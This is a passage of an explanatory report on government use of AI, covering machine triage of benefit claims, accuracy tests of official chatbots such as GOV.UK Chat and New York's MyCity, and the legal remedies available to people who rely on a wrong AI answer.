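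This looks like a good compromise, because the people who get a quick machine decision are the ones with least reason to want a human. Its weakness is that officers no longer see a normal mix of cases. Every application they refuse is one that the machine did not approve.

A made-up example shows how this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 of them qualify. If officers decide every case and are right 90% of the time, they wrongly refuse 80 people. Suppose instead that a machine first approves 600 applications, 590 of them correctly. The officers decide the other 400, of which 210 are from people who qualify and 190 from people who don't. If the officers are still right 90% of the time, they wrongly refuse only 21 people. However, the machine and the officers together wrongly approve 29 people, up from 20.

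But officers might become less accurate. Four in five of the applicants they saw used to qualify, and now barely half do. Officers who refuse almost every second application may come to expect refusals, and they know the machine didn't approve any of the applications they review. If this doubled their error rate for qualified people, they would wrongly refuse 42, still far fewer than 80. The total would exceed 80 only if they wrongly refused more than 38% of the qualified people they saw. So the design can reduce wrongful refusals overall while doubling the risk for the 210 qualified people whom the machine didn't approve.

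Those 210 are probably more likely than other applicants to have unusual jobs, finances or families, because a system that learns from past decisions most easily approves people who resemble earlier successful applicants. People with unusual circumstances are therefore more likely to end up with a suspicious officer, and they also wait longer. The machine helped to decide who was at risk of refusal, even though the department can truthfully say that a human made every refusal.

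Hiding the machine's assessment from officers would help only a little, because they would know that the machine had already approved the easy cases. A department could mix in a random sample of applications that the machine would have approved, without telling officers which they were. Officers would then have a reason to keep an open mind, and the department could see how often they refused those applications.

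Telling officers exactly what to check would also help. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which AI flags specific discrepancies in food assistance cases, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage a caseworker entered. Using risk scores alone to choose cases for review cost about seven times as much as combining them with these flags. The result relies on assumptions, including that 80% of flags point to real errors. Still, a reviewer can confirm or dismiss a payslip mismatch, while a "high risk" label encourages suspicion without giving the reviewer anything to check. Someone would still have to ask claimants about expenses they hadn't mentioned, because the flags wouldn't reveal them.

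### Discretion moves to the designers

The people who design a computer system have discretion even when the system itself has none. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis made this objection in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), which examined student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials once dealt with people directly and used their own judgement. Later they filled in screens that restricted their choices, and eventually computers handled nearly all cases. Discretion had moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts.

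Ruth's case shows how much power that can be. The regulations refer to a recognisable cycle of work, and a designer who automated averaging would have to define one. They would have to decide whether a shift "about every fifth week" counts or whether it must be exactly every fifth, and how many payslips a carer needs to prove the cycle. The designer's answers would apply to every claim rather than the single claim an official decides, and the designer might not realise that these are legal questions.

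Coglianese and Lehr also say that the people who create and oversee an algorithm keep important discretion, but they find this reassuring because it means humans remain in control. Coglianese adds that automation can stop thousands of officials from drifting from what the legislature wanted. This is a fair answer if the designers follow the law and other people can check their choices. A caseworker's habit of never averaging is hard to detect, but anyone allowed to read the code can easily find a line that does the same. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that agencies could settle an algorithm's design through public rulemaking. However, Digital Government Hub researchers reported that no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

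Discretion can also move upwards without a computer, as it did with the DWP's 2020 instructions on averaging. But a few staff still averaged earnings occasionally, which a program with the same instructions would never have done. Automation therefore makes it more important that somebody can depart from the rule. The Finnish right to a human review could allow this, but only if the reviewer is free to question the designers' choices. Ruth will get the same answer if her reviewer has to use the program's definition of a cycle.

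## How accurate AI explanations of public rules are

Some people act on an AI explanation without ever meeting an official, which would matter much less if nearly all the explanations were right. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured accuracy, but the testers counted different things as correct, so a score of 90% in one test isn't necessarily better than 78% in another.

### New York's chatbot

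The best-known failure, which predates these tests, involved a chatbot that New York City released in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. It was part of an overhaul of digital services called MyCity. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. Besides its mistake about tenants with housing vouchers, it gave incorrect answers that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

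The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city then warned users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some of them, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

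The reporters showed that the chatbot made serious mistakes, but not how often it made them. To measure that, a tester has to choose the questions beforehand and set a rule for marking the answers. Still, one of the mistakes was about the minimum wage, a published number that can be stated without assessing anyone's circumstances.

### The British government's scores for GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service has tested its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, on a much larger scale in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions using a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. The accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which the team attributes to its own changes and to better language models.

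Subject specialists and automated tools mark the answers together. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK sets for its published content, so an answer that covers only part of the question fails. The team says this was often why an answer failed. The headline figure therefore doesn't separate the false answers in the other 10% from those that are true but incomplete. The Government Digital Service's technical post lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, so the service could presumably publish a score for each.

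Some questions get no answer at all. During the web pilot, people sometimes phrased a question in a way that the system couldn't answer with confidence. The team then enabled it to ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If both rates hold, 1,000 such questions turn out like this:

| Result | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 90% of 880 | 792 |
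| Answer that is not fully accurate | 10% of 880 | 88 |
| No answer | 12% of 1,000 | 120 |

A person with a suitable question has about a four in five chance of a fully accurate answer. The 120 people who get no answer at least know to look elsewhere. The 88 who get a wrong or incomplete answer are more worrying, because they may not notice. People asked more than 15,000 questions in the first weeks after the app's users got access. If all of those had been within scope, about 1,300 of the answers would have been wrong or incomplete.

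Chance probably has little effect on these scores, since staff reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app study alone. The bigger concern is that assessors compare the answers with GOV.UK, not the law, so an answer about paying Ruth's aunt could be scored as accurate even if the DWP's page leaves out part of the rule.

The score also gives every failure the same weight, so a wrong "no" that stops someone from claiming thousands of pounds counts as much as a missing detail about where to send a form. The team says GOV.UK Chat does better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but its announcement gives no figures for those assistants.

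### Three questions about tax

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, the month it officially launched. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes how the chatbot handled three everyday questions.

One question was whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest has to file a tax return. The assistant correctly explained that people must register for self-assessment, the British system of tax returns, if their income from savings is over £10,000. It added that other circumstances might require a return, encouraged the user to check them, and outlined how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file. LITRG considered the reply comprehensive and useful.

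The assistant did badly on a question about giving a house to a sister. It said that no capital gains tax would arise, leaving out the rule that generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. Suppose a man bought a house for £150,000 and gives it to his sister when it is worth £250,000. He receives nothing, but he has made a gain of £100,000 for tax purposes and may owe tax on it. If the house had always been his own home, relief for main homes might reduce the tax to nothing, but the assistant's answer would give him no reason to think that the history of the house mattered.

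The last question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 has to repay the help they got with heating costs. The assistant began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The government reclaims that payment from people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, and a pension may be only part of someone's income. A pensioner with a second pension of £2,500 would have £35,500 and would have to repay the money. Further down, the assistant suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but the answer would seem definite to someone who read only the first sentence.

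LITRG says its tests suggested an accuracy below 90%, though it tried far fewer questions than the government did and asked only about tax. That is too few to cast doubt on the official score, but the answers are useful as examples of what "not fully accurate" can look like, and two of the three could have cost the person money.

### Whether the system finds the right page

An assistant can fail because it didn't find the relevant page, or because it had the page and misread it. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much each cause contributes. They collected 576 official pages from Canada, the United States and Australia on health, social protection, economic affairs and public safety. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from these pages, and two researchers checked every question against its page and kept 4,097. Each question had eight options, one or more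 of them correct, and a model scored only if it chose exactly the right set.

Ten models took the test with a web search tool. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 78.28%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 45.45%. Five volunteers answered 150 of the questions, with a search engine and as much time as they liked, and averaged 92.67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.33% on the same 150.

The researchers then retested each model on the questions it had got wrong, this time giving it the right page. No model failed again on more than 4.8% of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that means at most about one in 100 of all the questions it took. Misreading was therefore a minor problem. On average, the models hadn't searched in 34.5% of the failures, and in another 37.6% they had searched but hadn't found the page. In most of the remaining cases, the page was among the search results but the model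 chose wrongly.

The ten models did worst on local rules, averaging 56.7% on municipal questions compared with 65.6% on federal ones, perhaps because they had seen fewer local pages in training. Software also has trouble reaching some official information. Governing's *AI Is the New Front Door to Government. The Bots Need Help*, an opinion piece, blames agencies that put eligibility rules inside PDFs and interactive calculators. A person can click through a calculator, but an AI tool may find nothing there and use a more readable site instead. The piece recommends that agencies also put their rules and deadlines on ordinary web pages and show when they last updated them.

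The AI scores in *CIVI* are already out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The human score should also be read with caution, because the volunteers came from the researchers' own networks and had unlimited time, whereas call-centre staff have callers waiting. The marking was strict, with no credit for choosing only two of three correct options.

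Liu and colleagues made sure that each question could be answered from a single page. Their test therefore measures how well a system finds published facts, but not whether it would ask Ruth about her pension. Testing newer models wouldn't remove this limit.

### Answers from memory

Many people will ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT about benefits without ever opening a government app. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Open Data Institute in London, tested how well eleven models know British rules without looking anything up. A language model wrote 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. It phrased the questions like requests for advice on forums such as Reddit and gave each one an invented asker with an age, education level and income. The researchers tested most of the models on 7,355 of these questions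 and the ChatGPT models on samples of 500.

Since the answers were free text, the researchers needed a way to mark them. They had a small language model split every answer into single claims and check each claim against the reference answer. Precision is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

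score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference contains five facts, and a model makes eight claims, four of which are supported. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.8, and its score is about 0.62 out of a possible 1.

In the basic version of the test, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but individual scores varied a lot. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, so its typical answer was very good but a minority were very bad. Users can't easily tell which kind they have received.

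The models also almost never declined to answer. Even the most cautious abstained on only 1.4% of the questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat does not answer 12% of the questions within its scope. Leaving questions unanswered frustrates people, but it is one of the better reasons to prefer an official assistant. Majithia and colleagues likewise argue that models need to admit more often that they might be wrong.

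The scores are only a rough guide, because AI both wrote the reference answers and marked the results. The marking model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the eleven tested. The marking may have been generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made on average about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which were only about 500 characters long. Its score of 0.87 is hard to explain unless it repeated itself a great deal or the marking model accepted claims that the reference didn't support. However, the researchers found that the automated marking agreed well with human judgement on a sample of 100 outputs.

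### A fixed set of documents or the open web

GOV.UK Chat's designers avoid some of these problems by limiting it to official pages. An Icelandic experiment gives an idea of the drawbacks of such a limit. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Before the vote, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested a publicly funded service that answers questions about the EU (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026). They asked it the same 287 questions twice, once with Google's Gemini models writing the answers from a library of about 670 articles by experts, and once with the models searching the open web.

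Five students with a background in European affairs reviewed the results and judged that the library version answered the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the web version. When the library had nothing suitable, the system usually reported this. Among the answers that addressed the question, the reviewers rated 89% from the library version and 85% from the web version as factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

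The sources differed more. A reviewer flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually as untrustworthy. Those answers were about as fluent and relevant as the rest, so a reader would have had no warning. In a separate trial, Einarsson and colleagues gave the system a list of trusted sites to prefer, but this raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%.

A fixed library would probably be less of a drawback for a service like GOV.UK Chat than the experiment suggests. The Icelandic articles dated from 2011 to 2013, while departments can update the pages that GOV.UK Chat uses. Most of the questions were also about a political debate, where good sources disagree and there are many bad ones. For a question like Ruth's, the official page is the obvious source, and the assistant has to choose between saying nothing and searching elsewhere only when that page leaves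 something out. On this evidence, saying nothing is usually the better choice for a government, as long as the assistant tells people whom to ask.

### How often call-centre staff are right

Without an assistant, many people would phone, and the staff who answer make mistakes too. The best recent evidence comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Between February and May 2025, auditors called the Canadian tax agency 167 times with general questions. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 for each of three subjects, and separated the general questions in them from questions about the caller's own account.

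| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The very poor 17% result drew most of the attention. But staff did much better in the recordings, even on general questions. The auditors' questions may have been harder than those people normally ask. The samples are also small. Only about a fifth of answered calls are about general questions, so each figure for recorded general questions probably comes from around ten calls.

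Staff answered questions about the caller's own account better than general ones on individual tax and benefits, but worse on business tax. This slightly supports the plan to pass people from GOV.UK Chat to an adviser who can see their records. However, nearly half of the account questions were about using the agency's online portal, and explaining an error code or the status of an application is easier than explaining how a rule applies to someone's income.

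The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's chatbot, two on each subject. It got two right, while other publicly available AI tools got five. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains that Charlie followed fixed rules and didn't generate text, so it was an older kind of system than GOV.UK Chat. Six questions are too few to support much of a conclusion, because a tool that is right only half the time would get at least five out of six about once in nine attempts.

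The Canada Revenue Agency was already working on a replacement. In its briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency said that by early November its generative chatbot would draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* that the new version scored about 90% in the agency's own tests before release.

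The audit gives reason for caution about scores that an agency gives itself. The Canadian agency had reported since 2019 that over 87% of its calls were accurate and of good quality. The auditors reviewed a sample of its evaluations and found that the evaluators had missed errors and gaps. The agency had rated every business tax call in the sample as accurate and complete, but the auditors judged only half to be complete. One evaluator had passed a call after checking only one answer, although the other answers were wrong. Agents had little reason to worry about accuracy and completeness, which made up 9% of their performance score, compared with 45% for keeping to their schedule and handling calls quickly.

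None of this proves that an AI assistant is more accurate than call-centre staff. To show that, someone would have to put the same questions to both and have the same people mark the answers without knowing which came from the AI. The figures suggest that a good assistant probably matches hurried staff on general questions, but they are too weak to justify replacing advisers.

For many people, the alternative to an AI answer is no answer. In 2024/25, Canadian callers waited 31 minutes on average for an agent, and the agency sent another 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering an agent. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to reply in its pilots. An assistant no more accurate than the phone line would still help people who can't get through, provided they don't trust it more than they would trust a person.

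### What American agencies measure

The IRS runs some of the busiest government chatbots, with 25 million chatbot and voice bot sessions in the 2025 filing season (The Washington Times, 2026). Finding out how many of those sessions ended with a correct answer is much harder. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the IRS's use of AI in March 2026. GAO counted 126 active uses and called for action on staff skills, information quality and strategic management (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

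The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the tax agency, examined the chat tools more directly in a June audit, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, TIGTA found that the agency had no performance measures for the chat tools in its debt collection service and relied on data with significant inaccuracies. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* lists what the statistical reports did track, such as the number of chats, waiting times and total chatbot sessions.

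Even with perfect data, none of those numbers would measure whether an answer was wrong. A taxpayer who believes a false reply and leaves quickly is counted the same way as one who got the right reply. The agency has evaluated its telephone help lines for many years, so it should be able to do the same for a chatbot.

### Which questions are safe to answer

An assistant is most reliable when a current official page states the answer and the answer is the same for everyone. For example, the weekly earnings limit for Carer's Allowance is £204. The one-month deadline for requesting a mandatory reconsideration is similar, although a careful answer would mention that the DWP can accept a late request for a good reason. Models in the *CIVI* test rarely got such facts wrong once they had the right page. The system can still miss the page or find an outdated one, so an operator should regularly test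 the most common questions of this kind.

Answers are unreliable when they depend on facts the person left out. Suppose Ruth types, "I take home £214 a week. Can I get Carer's Allowance?" Her pension payments and the £20 she pays her neighbour bring her within the earnings limit, but the obvious reply is no because she gave only the £214, which is over it. She didn't mention the payments because she didn't know they counted, and the people who most need a rule explained are often the least able to supply the facts it depends on.

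The same thing went wrong with the heating payment. The question was clear and the assistant linked to the threshold on GOV.UK, but the answer depended on income that the assistant hadn't asked about. Stating the threshold more accurately wouldn't have helped. The assistant could have asked whether the person had any other income, or added the condition to its first sentence, for example "No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." GOV.UK Chat can already ask clarifying questions when the wording is ambiguous, but it would also have to ask when the wording is clear and a fact is missing.

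The large benchmarks provide little evidence about this skill. A tester could measure it by writing complete questions, removing one decisive fact from each, and checking whether the assistant asks for that fact or states the condition. For example, the assistant should say that Ruth appears to be within the limit in her normal week if the question mentions the pension and the neighbour, but ask about her deductions if it doesn't. An assistant that answered "no" to the shorter question would fail, even if it quoted the limit correctly.

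When the outcome depends on an official's discretion, as with averaging Ruth's pay, the assistant can't safely give a definite answer even with more facts. It can only explain that averaging is possible and that she has to make a claim to find out whether her pay will be averaged.

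## Who bears the loss when an official AI answer is wrong

Suppose an official assistant tells Ruth that the DWP will average her pay, so she can safely take home £260 every fifth week. She does this for a year. An official then reviews her award, decides not to average her pay, and finds that she was over the limit in ten weeks. She owes £864.50, and the DWP may add a £50 penalty. The assistant made no legal decision and the official acted within the regulations, but Ruth has lost money because she relied on the government's answer.

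Anyone who follows a wrong AI answer bears the loss, because the explanation has no legal force. Defenders of the division between explaining and deciding see that lack of force as a safeguard. Critics object that the government benefits when people follow its answers, for instance because fewer of them phone, but leaves them with the loss when an answer is wrong. The state could also spread that loss across all taxpayers, which one person can't do.

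### Why wrong advice rarely binds the American government

When humans gave the advice, American courts have mostly left the loss with the citizen. The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill*. Farmers in Idaho wanted to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with a government-owned insurer. They told its local agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres after earlier planting winter wheat there, and the agent said the whole crop qualified. After a drought destroyed most of it, the insurer refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

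The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held, five to four, that the regulations bound even farmers who had never heard of them, because the government had published them in the Federal Register, its official journal. Justice Jackson wrote in dissent that a farmer who tried to keep up with that journal "would never get time to plant any crops".

The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) are closer to Ruth's. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, had a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension for a time if he earned 80% or more of the current pay for his old job. When he had a chance to work overtime in 1986, he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him that he would lose the pension only if he went over the limit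 two years in a row, and gave him an official form that confirmed it. Both the advice and the form were out of date, because in 1982 Congress had changed the period to one year. Richmond earned $19,936 in 1986 and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

A lower court ordered the government to pay Richmond under estoppel, a doctrine that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The Supreme Court reversed the order because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only as a statute authorises, and no statute authorised a pension for someone with his earnings. If advice could create a right to payment, officials who disliked a restriction could defeat it by telling people that it didn't apply. The Court also expected that liability would lead to "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people who can't afford a lawyer would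 lose most. Suing for compensation wouldn't have helped Richmond either, since the federal law that allows many such claims excludes those based on misrepresentation.

The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government when no public money is at stake, but it noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

Some of this reasoning is stronger for AI, because an administration that wanted to get round a statute once had to instruct thousands of staff and could now change one assistant. Other parts are weaker. The Court thought it unrealistic to expect perfect advice from hundreds of thousands of employees across a continent, but an assistant is a single system that its operator can test before anyone uses it, so the government has less excuse for common mistakes.

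### When Congress pays for wrong advice

Congress can still choose to compensate people, as it did in 1989 after the Supreme Court rejected a claim from someone who had failed to apply for Social Security in time. The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* sets out the resulting rule. If wrong information from the agency led someone not to apply for monthly benefits, the agency can treat a later application as if it had arrived on the day it gave that information or the day the person first qualified, whichever is later. In one of the document's examples, a widow asks about benefits at 60 and an employee wrongly tells her to wait until 62. When she learns of the mistake, she can ask for the two years of benefits she missed.

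A rule like this for Carer's Allowance would pay about £3,370 to a carer who delayed claiming for a year because they were wrongly told they did not qualify. It is one of the few remedies for people who never received a determination.

However, it fits AI assistants badly, because the wrong information must come from "one of our employees", which a chatbot is not. The agency also won't accept information from another government body as proof, and the General Services Administration operates America.gov. Someone who relied on a wrong answer from America.gov about Social Security might therefore get nothing. Richmond had a similar problem early in his case, when an appeals board pointed out that he had asked the Navy rather than the agency that ran his pension.

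### Protection from tax penalties

In the United States, a taxpayer who relies on a mistaken IRS web page still owes the tax the law requires, according to the IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance*. But a taxpayer who relied on the page reasonably and in good faith doesn't have to pay a penalty that has a "reasonable cause" exception, such as the one for negligence. For example, if such a taxpayer underpaid by $1,000, they would avoid the usual 20% inaccuracy penalty of $200 but still owe the $1,000 plus interest.

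What counts as reasonable depends partly on who the taxpayer is. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) describes a lawyer who said he had relied on the instructions for a tax form. The Tax Court refused him relief because someone with his training should have sought professional advice. When the IRS has given wrong advice orally, it also considers whether it provided the correct information elsewhere. If that includes information in the tax code, this could count against people who can't understand the code.

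Written advice from IRS staff gives firmer protection. Under section 6404(f) of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the IRS must cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by an officer or employee. The taxpayer must have asked a specific question in writing, supplied adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the answer. Taxpayers who plan an unusual transaction can also request a private letter ruling, a formal answer that the IRS generally stands by if the taxpayer described the facts fully. Cauble (2015) points out that wrong informal advice leaves people worse off than wrong formal advice. The people who rely on informal advice are often those who can't afford anything else, since a private letter ruling costs thousands of dollars in fees alone.

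A chatbot's reply looks much like the advice in section 6404(f), because someone types a specific question and gets a specific written answer. But no officer or employee wrote it. The IRS's page on reliance doesn't mention chatbots, so it is safest to assume that their answers get the weaker protection for informal guidance.

None of this helps taxpayers who didn't claim a deduction because they were wrongly told they couldn't. If they discover the error after the deadline for correcting the return, they probably can't use the bad guidance to get more time.

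### When a British authority has to keep its word

English courts are somewhat more willing to hold a public body to what it told someone. The doctrine of legitimate expectation protects people who had good reason to expect the body to act as it had said. The statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", as Lord Justice Bingham put it in *MFK Underwriting*, a 1989 tax case. People who want the tax authority to stand by an answer must also have given it all the relevant facts.

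Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, brought the best-known successful claim. Her health authority had promised her and a few other patients that they could live in a purpose-built home for as long as they chose, then decided to close it. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because the authority had made it to a small group, about something it had the power to provide, and didn't have a good enough reason to break it.

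Ruth would find it hard to meet these conditions. "You appear to be within the limit" is neither clear nor unqualified, especially with a warning to check the guidance below it. The courts also generally won't use the doctrine to make an authority do something it has no power to do, and the DWP has no power to pay Carer's Allowance to someone who earns too much. It could keep a promise to average her pay, because the regulations allow averaging. If a DWP official who knew about her shifts had clearly promised this in writing, she would have an argument. Her argument would be much weaker if the promise came from GOV.UK Chat, because the Government Digital Service runs the assistant and doesn't decide benefit claims.

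She could complain instead. The DWP can make discretionary payments for losses caused by its maladministration, such as serious delay or misleading advice. If it refuses, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can investigate and recommend an apology or compensation, but the government doesn't have to comply. In 2024 the ombudsman recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women the DWP had told too late about a rise in their State Pension age. That December, ministers apologised but refused to pay.

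A wrong answer isn't automatically maladministration. A department could argue that it ran the assistant properly, tested it and warned people that it makes mistakes. A complaint would be much stronger if staff knew about a particular error and didn't correct it.

LITRG advises people who use GOV.UK Chat for tax questions to take screenshots of the answers. It also reminds them that they are still responsible for following the tax rules.

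### Why an airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake

A Canadian company was not protected from liability for its chatbot's wrong answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerned Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but got no refund.

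Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had a screenshot and won C$650.88 in damages for the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees.

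For several reasons, this decision doesn't carry over to public bodies. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling him a service, whereas a court might find that a department publishing free information to everyone owes no such duty. Air Canada could also pay from its own funds and was free to offer a cheaper fare than its policy required, while the DWP and the American pension agency can pay only what the law allows. In the United States, the exclusion of misrepresentation claims would block most similar lawsuits against the federal government. A small claims tribunal's ruling also doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

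Contract terms might also have changed the result. Air Canada tried to rely on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

The tribunal's point about checking is still awkward for governments. The Government Digital Service expects people who use GOV.UK Chat to compare its answers with the source pages, which is roughly what the tribunal said customers shouldn't have to do. A government can reply that it is explaining complicated law rather than its own refund policy. That is a fair reason for caution about difficult questions, but it does little to excuse getting a published threshold wrong.

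### What American agencies should tell people

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) addressed these problems in Recommendation 2022-3, which it adopted in June 2022, before most people had used a chatbot built on a language model. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) contains 20 recommendations, and agencies are free to ignore them. The most relevant ones ask agencies to:

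- say that the tool isn't human, and be open about its limits where the law is unclear or depends heavily on the facts
- let people keep a dated and timed written record of the conversation
- keep a public, searchable archive that explains changes to the tool
- consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against a penalty or other consequence, and announce the answer prominently
- tell people, including in the written record, if the agency thinks it can depart from the tool's answer.

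These recommendations make the risk visible but mostly leave it with the public. An agency could comply in full by deciding that people who relied on a wrong answer have no defence, and announcing that prominently. Even that would have been an improvement in 2022. In The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky report that the tools they studied gave users few or no warnings that they couldn't legally rely on the answers.

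The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has also asked for a prominent disclaimer beside unpublished tax guidance. But it doesn't consider a disclaimer enough. It says it is "simply unfair" that the IRS might change its position and demand more tax from people who had relied on the earlier one.

### Whether people heed warnings

No study seems to have directly tested whether a warning on an official chatbot changes what people do. The closest evidence is Cauble's survey of 2,191 American adults on how people understand official tax guidance. Each participant read about a taxpayer with one of four problems. In one, a woman wins a refrigerator in a raffle and has the organisers send it to a friend, but she is still taxed on its value. Participants saw real text from an IRS publication, real screenshots from the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented conversation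 with the IRS helpline.

Depending on the group, 29% to 95% of people had a wrong or possibly wrong understanding of the guidance. Of these, 53% to 75% were very or extremely confident that they had understood it, almost the same range as among people who got it right (53% to 76%). People therefore couldn't tell from their own confidence when to check.

Many also assumed the law would protect them. In the two cases where the guidance could make the tax treatment seem too generous, 41% and 48% thought the taxpayer would escape a penalty. In the two where it could make the treatment seem too strict, 56% and 52% expected the taxpayer to get extra time to correct the return, even though this is the protection the law is least likely to give.

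The survey shows that even careful wording can be misunderstood. One of the Interactive Tax Assistant's questions described trips taken merely for general health, "even if the trip is made on the advice of a doctor". The wording was meant to convey that a doctor's advice isn't enough, but many participants concluded that it was required. Another participant trusted an answer about false teeth, reasoning that the tool would surely have asked more questions if there were an exception. The survey didn't test a disclaimer, so it can't show that one would fail, but a general notice such as "this is not advice" wouldn't tell that person which question was missing.

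A disclaimer on an AI answer may protect the authority more reliably than the person it is supposed to warn, because it can have legal effects even if nobody reads it. It can make reliance on the answer look less reasonable, which weakens a claim for penalty relief, and an English court could treat it as a "relevant qualification" that prevents a legitimate expectation.

### Four remedies

A government could respond to wrong answers with a disclaimer, a saved transcript, relief from penalties or a promise to stand by what its assistant says. The table shows how each would affect Ruth. It assumes that the promise would bind only the authority and that Ruth could still challenge a wrong "no".

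| Remedy | Cost to the authority | If a wrong "yes" leads to a debt | If a wrong "no" stops a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Almost nothing | She owes everything | She gets nothing back |
| Saved transcript | Storage and data protection | She has evidence but still owes the debt | She has evidence but no right to backdating |
| Penalty relief | Lost penalties and staff time | She saves £50 | No effect |
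| Binding answer | Wrong payments and much more checking | She keeps the money | No effect without a right to claim late |

A disclaimer helps only if it persuades Ruth to check before she acts. A transcript is more useful than it first appears, because most of the other remedies depend on proof. The Social Security Administration prefers written evidence and won't accept a person's word alone. Moffatt's screenshot showed exactly what the chatbot had written. The transcript needs to include the question as well as the answer, so that the authority can tell whether the assistant made a mistake or Ruth left out her extra shifts.

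Penalty relief is cheap, but its value depends on the size of the penalty. A taxpayer spared a 20% penalty saves a substantial amount. Ruth would save only £50, while the average new Carer's Allowance overpayment in 2023/24 was £988.

Only a binding answer would cover that debt. Honouring wrong answers might be affordable for simple questions. If 100,000 carers asked an assistant about their earnings, and 1% received a wrong "yes" and ran up an average overpayment, it would cost £988,000. But binding answers would change people's behaviour, since someone could rephrase a question until the assistant said "yes", then save that transcript. Two carers with identical earnings might also have different rights because one happened to word the question in a way that got a "yes". The authority would probably respond as the Supreme Court predicted, by refusing to answer difficult questions.

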